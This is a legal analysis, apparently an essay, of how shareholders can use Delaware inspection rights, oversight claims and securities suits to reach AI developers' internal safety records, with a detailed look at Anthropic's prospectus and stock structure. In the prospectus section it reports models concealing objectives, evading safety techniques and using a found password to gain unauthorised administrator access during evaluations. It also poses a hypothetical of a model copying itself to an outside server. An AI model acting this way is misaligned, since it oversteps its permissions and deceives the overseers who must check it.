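But the same inference can protect directors when no other document shows that they knew about a problem. In 2012 the FDA searched Pharmacy's premises under a warrant, and federal prosecutors sent AmerisourceBergen a subpoena. The board's minutes mentioned neither. The directors had signed an annual report that disclosed the subpoena, so Glasscock inferred that they knew about it and had not dealt with the underlying problem. But the shareholders had not adequately alleged that the directors knew about the search, so he could not infer that they had consciously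 ignored it.

The inference can also give an incomplete picture. Glasscock (2023) dismissed the case in a second opinion, also titled *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, after an investigation by a special committee of one independent director. The committee's report, which had 420 exhibits, described an audit committee that met about ten times a year and heard about compliance at roughly half of those meetings. It concluded that most of the directors had not breached their duties. Glasscock had to decide whether the special committee was independent, its investigation adequate and its conclusions reasonable. He did not hold a trial on what the directors had done, so his dismissal does not prove the original inference was wrong.

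### Why good minutes help keep emails private

The 2025 amendments to Section 220 give companies another reason to keep formal records. If a shareholder can find the answer to a question in the minutes, the shareholder will struggle to show the compelling need that the statute requires for access to emails. Debevoise advises companies that the amendments make formal board materials especially important.

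However, this mainly gives boards a reason to have minutes, and only a weak reason to make them informative, since uninformative minutes were enough to stop the Dayforce shareholders from getting notes of closed board sessions.

The amendments may also make it harder to draw conclusions from missing documents. A company can now produce everything on the statutory list while withholding a safety briefing that the directors read but did not act on. Its directors could argue that a gap in the production proves little, because the statute no longer entitles shareholders to everything the board saw. The shareholder could reply that the company was free to volunteer the briefing. That is a good reply if the briefing would have helped the directors, but the company had no reason to volunteer one that would have hurt them, and the shareholder may never learn that it exists.

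### Board reports quoted as red flags

Boards also have a reason to write less, because shareholders quote their reports against them, as the pension funds did in the second Boeing suit. Zurn warned against turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, citing a 2016 case about Capital One in which the judge had rejected a "diffuse" theory that several years of routine reports amounted to a series of red flags. She added that updates on general risks may show that a reporting system is working. Her reasoning gives directors less reason to worry about receiving detailed reports.

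Her reasoning gives managers a different incentive when they word those reports. Boeing's 2022 and 2023 compliance reports treated production and quality as a high-priority risk, a category that included false certifications. But they also described what managers were doing about the problem, and Zurn noted that they "did not disclose a need for board action". A manager who wanted to protect the directors could attach a corrective plan to every alarming slide and never write that the board needed to act.

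Debevoise advises recording the diagnosis, the person responsible and the response along with each risk. That is sensible management if the plans are real, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has only the pleadings and the documents, and may struggle to tell a serious plan from a routine one.

Glasscock demanded more in 2020. AmerisourceBergen had hired lawyers to review Pharmacy's part of the business, but he found nothing in the records that showed a "tangible reaction to" the compliance failures rather than a review of them. Boeing's papers listed specific measures, so the two rulings are consistent. Together they suggest that a board needs evidence of specific action, though Zurn did not require the action to work.

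### How warnings stay out of the record

AmerisourceBergen's minutes show how little a formal record can contain. Michael Mullen, a former chief operating officer of the division that included Pharmacy, had filed a whistleblower suit over the leftover drugs in October 2010. The board disclosed the suit that November, but Pharmacy kept selling the syringes until January 2014. To show that they had monitored Mullen's allegations, the directors cited minutes in which the only legible text was a list of topics, such as an update on the status of a whistleblower case. Some entries did not even make clear which case the directors had discussed. Glasscock drew the inference against them. (The company had redacted the minutes, so the originals may have contained more.)

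Agendas can be damaging too. In the months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing's audit committee addressed the accident in five-minute slots that also covered other subjects. Radin and Glasser (2021), in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, warn companies that judges will assume a subject with a five-minute slot received five minutes of discussion, and that shareholders will argue, often successfully at the motion-to-dismiss stage, that "what isn't documented didn't happen".

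Involving lawyers can keep a warning from shareholders, but it can also make it harder for directors to show that they acted on it. AmerisourceBergen withheld its outside lawyers' report on Pharmacy's part of the business as privileged. The directors then tried to rely on the review to show that they had responded to Mullen. Glasscock gave them little credit for it because nobody outside the company knew what the lawyers had recommended.

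Managers sometimes keep information off the board slides, as Teligent's did with an FDA inspection. Others brief directors orally or take the slides back after the meeting. Taking them back makes little legal difference if the company keeps a copy, but if no copy exists, a judge cannot order a substitute. AmerisourceBergen's directors held five to seven formal meetings a year and a monthly phone call. Such calls can keep directors well informed, but shareholders will learn little about them unless someone takes notes.

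Disappearing messages are a problem mainly among staff. Google deleted its internal chats after a day unless employees chose to keep them. In a lawsuit brought by the game maker Epic, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats, and he later let the jury assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. In 2024, another federal judge criticised Google's efforts to avoid a paper trail but imposed no sanctions.

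Boards now also need a policy on software that transcribes meetings. Lawyers commonly advise them to keep such tools out of the boardroom, or to delete the transcript once the directors have approved the minutes. A transcript would be excellent evidence of oversight because it would show whether anyone questioned a reassuring presentation. It would also preserve every careless remark, and the company would have to produce the transcript in discovery if it still existed and was relevant.

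Companies have legitimate reasons to keep minutes short. Directors may ask fewer basic questions if they expect strangers to read the minutes, and a detailed account of how users got around a model's safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked. It is hard to know how common the more evasive practices are. Court rulings establish that particular companies kept poor records, but such companies may be overrepresented in the rulings because they are more likely to lose early rulings and attract attention.

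### The duty to preserve documents

Delaware's corporate statute requires an officer to record the proceedings of board meetings but doesn't specify how much detail to include. A company may also routinely delete old messages unless a specific law requires it to keep them. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, however, it must preserve relevant records, which usually means telling employees to stop deleting them and switching off automatic deletion. A fatal accident or an inspection demand alleging wrongdoing would normally trigger this duty.

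A Court of Chancery judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and they are lost and can't be replaced. If the party acted recklessly or deliberately, the judge can presume that the records were unfavourable or even decide the case against it. Federal judges must find intent before imposing those harsher sanctions. When Laster sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg over her deleted emails, he required her to prove her defences by clear and convincing evidence instead of the usual lower standard. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

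These penalties deter people from destroying evidence, but do not stop them from leaving things unwritten. If the head of safety at an AI developer warns the directors by phone, there is no document to preserve. The penalties may even encourage such calls, because a written warning becomes risky to delete once a lawsuit seems likely.

### One warning, four possible records

Suppose an AI developer promises in its safety framework to maintain a safeguard against the use of its models in cyberattacks. Staff find that the safeguard does not work on a new model, but the company releases the model anyway. Criminals use the model to attack banks, and the developer loses billions of dollars from lawsuits and departing customers. California's SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so shareholders can argue that the company broke the law.

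| | Board records describe safety reporting | Board records are silent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Directors were warned** | Shareholders can prove knowledge. The claim probably survives if the directors ignored the warning, and probably fails if the records show managers working on a fix | A red-flags claim fails unless another document or a witness proves the warning. If one does, the silence suggests that the directors did nothing |
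| **Directors were not warned** | The records show regular safety reports that omitted this problem. The claim probably fails | An information-systems claim may survive, as it did against Blue Bell's directors |

If board records don't mention a risk, a shareholder inspecting them can't tell whether anyone warned the directors orally. Either way, the shareholder's complaint would probably allege that the board had no reporting system. If the complaint survived a motion to dismiss, the directors would have to answer questions under oath, and those who had received a warning might have to admit it. Keeping a central legal risk out of the records is therefore a poor strategy for the board responsible for it.

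Vague minutes are safer for directors than detailed ones. If the minutes recorded eight times a year that a committee had "discussed model safety", they would help show that a reporting system existed, weakening the information-systems claim, without showing that the directors knew about the broken safeguard. Directors who had heard the warning and ignored it would be well protected unless a whistleblower or, as at AmerisourceBergen, a signed securities filing revealed what they knew.

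If no law had required the safeguard, the directors would probably win in all four situations, because a judge would treat the danger as a business risk.

### Informed boards or well-documented ones

The threat of liability encourages boards to inform themselves. Blue Bell's directors and Boeing's first group of directors faced liability because nobody regularly told them about safety, and other boards can avoid the same claim by setting up a committee and demanding reports. Directors who intend to act on bad news also have little to fear from written warnings. They are safest when the records contain the warning, their decision and the follow-up.

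Beyond that point, directors have more incentive to document their oversight well than to oversee well. Directors who prefer not to intervene benefit from vague warnings and from reports in which managers always have a plan. Zurn did not fault Boeing's directors because their papers admitted that efforts to stop false certifications were not working, but a cautious lawyer at another company might still advise leaving out such an admission.

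## How securities-fraud suits reach internal documents

Keeping an alarming report off the board's slides may protect the directors, but it does not protect the company if its executives have told investors that there is no problem. In a securities suit, shareholders compare those public statements with what people inside the company knew. If the suit reaches discovery, shareholders can request the emails and test reports that they now mostly cannot get under Section 220.

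### Rule 10b-5 and Section 11

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The investor must prove that the defendant, with scienter, made a false or misleading statement of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has made reliance easier to show by letting judges presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on them.

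The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that, under the rule's ban on misleading statements, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission. An AI developer would probably be safe from such a suit if it published nothing about a dangerous test result, but not if it announced that its model had passed nine safety tests and left out a tenth that it failed.

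Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement, even if everyone involved was honest. The company files this document, which includes the prospectus, before selling shares to the public. Directors, the officers who signed it and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was true.

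| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement likely to influence investors | The registration statement as it stood when it took effect |
| Who can sue | Investors who traded while the statement distorted the price | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |
| State of mind | Intent or severe recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; others can prove a reasonable investigation |
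| Silence | Not enough by itself | Enough if the rules required disclosure |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The defendants must disprove it |

The investigation defence could be very useful for learning what a board understood about AI risk, because directors who rely on it have to show what they asked about the company's dangers before the sale and what answers they received. In an oversight suit, by contrast, shareholders have to find that evidence themselves.

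### Pleading before discovery

Congress passed the PSLRA in 1995 because it believed lawyers were suing whenever a share price fell, then using the cost of discovery to extract settlements. Under the Act, a Rule 10b-5 complaint must identify each misleading statement and explain why it misled investors. It must also state specific facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter.

During the Act's halt on discovery, a judge may allow only specific requests that are necessary to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. Needing documents to write a better complaint does not count as undue prejudice, since Congress meant to stop plaintiffs from using discovery that way. In the WorldCom accounting scandal, a New York judge let investors have documents that the company had already given to government investigators, partly because other claimants had better information while negotiating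 over the bankrupt company's money. Other judges have refused similar requests.

The exception for preserving evidence is also narrow, because the Act already requires both sides to keep relevant documents during the halt. A shareholder would need a specific reason to fear that documents will be lost, such as evidence that a developer was about to delete the logs of a model's safety tests.

Plaintiffs therefore need inside facts before they can demand internal documents. Frank Seinfeld made much the same objection to the credible-basis test for inspection. The objection has more force in securities suits, because a strong inference of fraud requires far more evidence than a credible basis for suspecting possible wrongdoing.

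Section 11 plaintiffs face the same halt in federal court but have less need for inside information, since they don't have to show what anyone knew. They can also sue in state courts, where judges disagree about whether the halt applies. Many companies have closed off that option with charter clauses that require federal court, which the Delaware Supreme Court approved in 2020. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, requires its shareholders to take such claims to arbitration.)

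### Former employees as witnesses

Plaintiffs' lawyers usually try to get around this circular problem by hiring investigators to call former employees of the company. The complaint then describes those employees by job and dates of employment without naming them.

In the leading case on scienter, shareholders cited 27 confidential sources to allege that Tellabs, a maker of telephone network equipment, had exaggerated demand for its products. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that an inference of scienter is strong only if it is "cogent" and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The court did not say how much weight confidential sources deserve, so the federal appeals courts have developed their own tests.

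The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, said in 2007 that judges should usually discount unnamed witnesses steeply, because nobody can assess the motives of a person they can't identify. But when the Tellabs case returned to the court the next year, the court let the suit proceed. The unnamed witnesses in that case were numerous, and their jobs put them in a position to know the facts first-hand.

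The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether the complaint gives enough detail to show that a witness is reliable and has personal knowledge, and whether the witness's account itself points to scienter. An engineer who attended the meeting where the chief executive saw a failed test result would help much more than one who assumed the chief executive had heard about it.

The witness can sometimes describe the document instead of supplying it. Investors accused the chip designer Nvidia of hiding how much of its revenue came from cryptocurrency miners. They relied on former employees who described the sales data its chief executive reviewed, and on outside experts who estimated what the data would have shown. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed the case to continue. Nvidia asked the Supreme Court to require plaintiffs to plead the contents of internal documents they rely on. The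 Court took the case but dismissed it in December 2024 without deciding the question. In California, a shareholder can therefore still rely on a good description of an internal report that nobody outside the company has read.

Witnesses sometimes take back what they said, as happened when shareholders sued Boeing over delays to the 787 Dreamliner. The judge dismissed their first complaint but accepted a later version because it cited an engineer said to have direct knowledge of test results that had reached senior executives. Questioned under oath, the man denied most of the account and said he had worked for a contractor, not for Boeing. The shareholders' lawyers had never spoken to him and had relied on an investigator who could not verify what he told her. In 2013, the Seventh Circuit upheld the suit's later dismissal and told the trial judge to consider sanctions against the lawyers.

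A recantation doesn't always show that the original account was false. In a suit against Lockheed Martin the same year, Judge Jed Rakoff heard from witnesses who had disowned their statements. He concluded that an investigator had coaxed some into presenting guesses as facts, but that some had later felt pressured to deny things they had in fact said. Former employees may fear for their severance pay or their next job, and many don't realise that a lawyer will quote them.

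Leaks, government reports and inspected records carry less of this risk, and plaintiffs combine them when they can. The *Corrected Consolidated Amended Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2024), filed over Boeing's door plug by the Ohio Public Employees Retirement System and other pension funds, drew on inspected board records, the accounts of whistleblowers who had gone public, and government findings. It included federal securities claims as well as oversight claims.

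### The Google+ memo

The most relevant case involving a technology company began with a leak. In March 2018, while Facebook was facing criticism over Cambridge Analytica, Google found a bug in its social network, Google+. For about three years, the bug had let outside apps read profile information that users had marked private. It affected up to 500,000 accounts.

Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosing the bug would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and comparisons with Facebook. According to the investors' complaint, chief executive Sundar Pichai approved a decision to say nothing. That April and July, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed from an earlier list, which had said privacy failures *could* harm the business. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed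 the bug and the memo in October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

Rhode Island's pension fund led the securities suit. A trial judge dismissed it, but the Ninth Circuit revived the central claims in June 2021. It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already begun. It also found a strong inference of scienter, because the complaint alleged that Alphabet's leaders had read the memo before the quarterly reports went out. Google had fixed the bug by then, but the court reasoned that fixing software does not undo damage to a company's reputation or its exposure to regulators.

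The memo helped the investors because it showed that executives knew about the bug, and its predictions suggested that they understood why investors would care. A safety researcher's warning that a model is dangerous might show only that executives knew of the danger. A warning that regulators would halt the model's release if they learned of the danger would be much better evidence of materiality.

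The Ninth Circuit also upheld the dismissal of claims over Google's general statements about protecting users' privacy, because the statements were too vague. Alphabet settled the remaining claims for $350 million in 2024. There was no trial, so the public still knows about the memo mainly because someone gave it to a newspaper. Google might have tried to withhold the memo as privileged in an ordinary lawsuit, since lawyers had helped write it.

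The Supreme Court agreed to review a similar ruling against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, but dismissed the appeal in November 2024. The rule on hypothetical risks therefore still applies in California, where several leading AI developers are based. Some other appeals courts have been less willing to treat a list of risks as a statement about the past.

### Boeing's federal securities case

Unlike the Delaware oversight suit, the class action over the door plug reached discovery. Rhode Island's fund filed the first complaint on January 30, 2024, twenty-five days after the accident, according to its law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow. The investors alleged that after the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing overstated its commitment to safe aircraft while putting profit first.

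That September Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to dismiss the case and told Boeing that it had a "real problem" (Foretek, 2024, *Boeing Loses Bid To Toss Investor Suit Over Blowout*). The investors had sued the company and four current or former executives, so the case depended on whether those executives' assurances matched conditions in the factories. Boeing then had to produce documents, though the Delaware plaintiffs could not use them in their own complaint.

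In March 2025 Brinkema let people who had owned Boeing stock between January 7, 2021 and January 8, 2024 sue as a group. The Fourth Circuit reversed her on July 20, 2026, because the investors had not offered an adequate method of calculating damages for the whole class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The court sent the case back to her without deciding whether Boeing had misled anyone. Losing the class would weaken the investors' bargaining position considerably, since few shareholders can afford to sue alone, but it would not undo the disclosure of documents their lawyers have already received.

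A federal judge in Illinois reached a different result on the same accident. In March 2026, the judge dismissed most of the claims that the College Retirement Equities Fund and others had brought against Boeing over the 737 MAX. Chiem (2026), in *Boeing Must Face Trimmed 737 Max Securities Fraud Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs may pursue claims over some statements made after the crashes but nothing tied to the door plug. In the ruling, *College Retirement Equities Fund v. Boeing Co* (2026), the judge applied the same PSLRA pleading standard that Brinkema had applied in Virginia. Whether shareholders reach the documents can therefore depend on which statements they challenge and which judge hears the case.

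In an unusual variation, the Ohio and Oklahoma pension funds sued on Boeing's behalf. They alleged that false statements about safety had inflated the share price, so Boeing had overpaid when it bought back shares from employees, including some of the defendants. They also alleged that the directors had misled shareholders in the papers for their annual votes. The Virginia court let federal claims over misleading statements continue, and shareholders with such claims can get discovery without proving that a board ignored red flags.

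### How many AI suits concern safety

Securities suits that mention AI are now common, but very few are about the dangers of AI. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a study by the economic consulting firm CRA, found 87 class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026, including 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. About a quarter included a Section 11 claim.

CRA sorted the allegations into overlapping categories:

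| Alleged misstatement | Cases out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Demand for AI products, or the money they would make | 67 |
| Exaggerated AI capabilities ("AI washing") | 37 |
| Hidden limitations or failures | 25 |
| Inadequate disclosure of AI risks | 24 |
| Research and investment | 19 |
| Test results or outside validation | 7 |
| Costs | 6 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 |

There is no category for safety. CRA illustrates the closest-sounding one, the 24 cases about risk disclosure, with a complaint that Reddit played down how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI-generated search summaries.

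Shah, Riper and Nasta's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* used a narrower definition and counted 51 cases from 2020 to 2025. At least four of these involved physical safety. Investors sued General Motors over its Cruise robotaxis, Tesla over its driving software, Evolv over a weapons scanner that missed some weapons, and TuSimple over self-driving trucks. TuSimple's $189 million settlement was the largest in the study, and the median was about $4 million. No case described in either study concerns the dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose model.

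The Cruise and Evolv cases suggest what a suit over such a model would need. In the Cruise case, General Motors had called its cars "safer than human drivers". The judge dismissed some of the investors' claims as puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable investor would rely on, but allowed the claim that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight the cars required. Evolv's investors alleged that the public version of an outside test report differed from the private version the company received. An AI developer might similarly publish a favourable summary of an outside safety evaluation that leaves out the worst findings, and a shareholder could prove the omission with a single document.

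Few of these suits advance quickly. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of the first nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI cases, issued between 2023 and mid-2025, which found that judges dismissed at least part of every complaint. Many plaintiffs could amend their complaints and refile.

### Suing over Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is the obvious document to test. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company filed it publicly on October 26, 2026, and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX had used 38 pages for its risk factors.

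Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (both quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Given these disclosures, an investor who lost money in an AI disaster would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the possibility.

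Even a frank warning about a risk does not protect a company if the event has already happened, as in the Google+ suit against Alphabet. Suppose a prospectus said only that a model might one day copy itself to an outside server, when one had already done so before the share sale. A shareholder could bring a similar claim, and under Section 11 would not have to show that any executive knew about the incident.

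Anthropic reduced this risk by reporting some past events as facts. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. That statement is easier to challenge than any of the warnings, because an internal report with contrary evidence could show that it was misleading.

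The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". A shareholder might add that "could" is a half-truth when the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. But Amodei gave that estimate in public, and omitting information that investors already have is unlikely to distort the share price. Boeing defeated part of a class action over the 737 MAX crashes because investors already knew that the aircraft would not return to service in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*.

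Reassuring statements are easier to attack than warnings, but usually only if they are specific. Before its listing, Anthropic spoke of its "strongest safeguards" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*), which a judge would probably call puffery. Boeing's investors got further with general statements about safety, though, perhaps because the company made them while answering for two crashes.

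The statement "We believe our safeguards are effective" falls somewhere in between. In a 2015 Section 11 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis. If the developer's own testers had just reported that the safeguards failed, investors could argue that the developer should have told them.

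The most promising targets are probably the technical reports that developers publish with new models, since these describe specific tests and results. Having written them for customers and researchers may not protect a developer. In 1998 the federal appeals court in New York held that detailed drug advertisements in medical journals could support a Rule 10b-5 claim, because analysts might use them to value the company. Analysts are at least as likely to be interested in an AI model's test results.

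To sue, investors must also have lost money. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, fell, and then gained 56% in six days, according to the German report *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026). Section 11 damages count the purchase price only up to the offering price. Someone who bought at $111.50 and sold at $80 before suing would have lost $31.50 a share but could claim at most $3. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor would have to show that the price fell because the truth came out. A test failure that stays concealed does not move the price, so nobody can sue over it, however dangerous the model is.

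Nobody appears to have filed a securities class action against Anthropic by early December 2026. Investors can still bring a Section 11 claim within a year of discovering the misstatement, but no later than three years after the offering. They will find it harder to trace their shares to the offering once older shares mix with the new ones in the market.

### Departing researchers

Safety researchers who leave AI companies seem like obvious candidates for confidential witnesses, and some have spoken publicly. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that leading developers were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% within the decade and wrote that Anthropic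 does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The State of AI, a news site.

These statements would add little to a complaint because they are opinions about the future, the public has read them, and they are broadly consistent with what Anthropic told investors. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan would matter if the company had claimed to have one.

A useful witness could contradict a particular statement. A former tester might say, for example, that a model failed a named evaluation in March, that she presented the result to the chief executive, and that the company reported a pass in April. That account would probably satisfy the Ninth Circuit even if she had taken no documents when she left. Taking documents could expose her to a lawsuit.

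A witness from an AI developer would find it hard to stay anonymous. The description "a production manager at a Midwestern plant" could fit dozens of people, but only a handful may have run a given evaluation at an AI developer. The company could also ask to question the witness under oath once discovery began, as Boeing did with the engineer in the Dreamliner case.

Whistleblower protections would not help her much either. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to company managers, and federal rules protect people who report securities violations to the Commission. Neither clearly covers a conversation with a shareholder's lawyer. She may also own a lot of the company's stock, so a successful suit could cost her money.

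## Which AI developers and investors these routes can reach

A safety researcher who leaves an AI company often keeps shares in it. What she can do with them depends on the law of the state where the company is incorporated, on its charter and bylaws, and on whether the shares trade publicly. In early December 2026 the main developers and their largest backers stood as follows:

| Company | Listed? | Incorporated in | Who controls the votes | Main limits on inspection and suits |
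|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | A trust elects most directors; the founders have 50.1% of general votes | Section 220; $2 million of stock to enforce the balancing duty |
| OpenAI | No | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation | A non-profit foundation appoints the directors | Section 220, for the few who own shares; 2% of the stock to enforce the balancing duty |
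| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Since June 2026 | Texas | Elon Musk, with about 85% | Narrower inspection; 3% of the stock for a derivative suit; arbitration; no class actions |
| Alphabet | Yes | Delaware | Its founders, through shares with ten votes each | Section 220 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Washington | No single shareholder | Washington's inspection statute |
| Amazon | Yes | Delaware | No single shareholder | Section 220; derivative suits only in the Court of Chancery |
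| Meta | Yes | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each | Section 220 |
| Nvidia | Yes | Delaware | No single shareholder | Section 220 |

Delaware's rules therefore cover six of the eight. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where the statute also requires a proper purpose but gives shareholders access to fewer kinds of records, mainly accounting records, the shareholder list and excerpts from board minutes.

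Anthropic and OpenAI might have moved their legal home out of Delaware. In June 2026, the head of stewardship at New York State's pension fund said that avoiding Texas would address many of investors' concerns about the two companies' expected share sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026).

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public benefit. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the stated benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. The company has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail:

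| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

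Shareholders don't need voting shares to inspect records under Section 220. Rhode Island's pension fund won its inspection case against Paramount with non-voting shares, and a person with one Class A share can send Anthropic a demand. But Anthropic warns that Class A shareholders' votes will generally not affect the result. A shareholder who found something alarming in the minutes could not realistically use it to replace the board, though they might at Microsoft or Amazon. The exception is when the founders deadlock, because the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

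The trustees are a more promising audience. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because the usual mechanisms of corporate law "push directors to prioritize the financial interests of stockholders". The trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 they were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given a guardian of their mission power to override investors. The two besides Anthropic, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, have both had bitter fights over control.

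Anthropic's trust could also make an oversight suit harder, because demand futility depends on whether the directors are impartial. Facebook's shareholders could point to directors' close ties with Zuckerberg. At Anthropic, trustees who own no shares choose most of the board, so shareholders would probably need evidence that those directors themselves knew of wrongdoing and ignored it.

The suit itself would belong in Delaware. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached its charter and bylaws to its registration statement. A shareholder can therefore check which courts they name before filing. Neither document can bar an oversight suit from Delaware's courts. Section 115 of the state's corporate statute lets a company require that internal corporate claims, including claims for breach of fiduciary duty, be brought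 only in Delaware, but it forbids the company to exclude them from Delaware's courts.

### The suit to enforce the balancing duty

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of Alphabet or Meta, can sue alleging that the directors failed to balance the three interests. Section 367 in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

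At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys 24,097 shares. The alternative threshold, 2% of all shares, would be almost impossible to meet. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. That implies about 17 billion shares in all, so 2% is roughly 340 million shares, worth some $28 billion. Listing on Nasdaq therefore made this suit far easier to bring. Several small investors can pool their holdings to reach $2 million, and one mid-sized pension fund would probably have enough alone.

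The number of shares plaintiffs need depends on the price on the day they sue. Anthropic's chief financial officer sold some of his stock at about $90 on November 27 (Rao 2026, *Form 4*), and at that price about 22,200 shares were enough. Plaintiffs need more shares when the price falls, as it is likely to do after a safety disaster. A fund that bought exactly 24,097 shares in the offering would hold only $1.4 million of stock if the price fell to $60, and could not sue without buying more or finding an ally.

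Winning is much harder than meeting the threshold. Directors satisfy their duties if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that at least one person of ordinary good sense would approve. Under a charter clause excusing directors from damages, failing to strike the balance does not count as bad faith unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A successful plaintiff might therefore obtain an order requiring the board to reconsider, but probably no money. People harmed by an AI model can't bring this claim unless they own shares, because the statute gives the intended beneficiaries no rights against the directors.

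The condition most useful to a shareholder is that the decision be informed. A board that released a model without asking what the safety tests had found would have trouble meeting it, and the minutes should record what the directors asked for. The statute also requires the board to set objectives for its public benefit, adopt standards to measure progress, and report to shareholders on both at least every two years. Adopting a standard is plainly a board action, so the papers behind it should fall within Section 220's list even if "actions taken" is read narrowly. Other listed companies have no duty to create such records.

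Section 367 should not restrict an ordinary Caremark claim. A shareholder who alleges that directors knowingly let the company break California's SB 53 is not complaining about how they balanced competing interests, so one share held at the right time should be enough. Anthropic could reply that most safety complaints are really about balance. That reply would be good if no law required the missing safeguard, but then the Caremark claim would be weak anyway. Section 367 also mentions only suits, not inspection. A company might object that a small shareholder can't need records for a suit they cannot bring, but since the AmerisourceBergen decision, shareholders have not had to say what they will do with the records.

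There are few precedents. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names only three smaller listed companies with Anthropic's legal form: the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva. Experts interviewed for the article thought Anthropic had wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. A vague standard protects directors much as a vague safety framework does.

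### Buying shares after the event

Delaware's contemporaneous-ownership rule is another obstacle for most of Anthropic's public shareholders. Section 327, in the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders*, requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time of the conduct in question, or to have received it later by operation of law, such as by inheritance. The rule stops people from buying stock in order to sue over earlier conduct. Section 367 keeps it in force for suits over the balancing duty.

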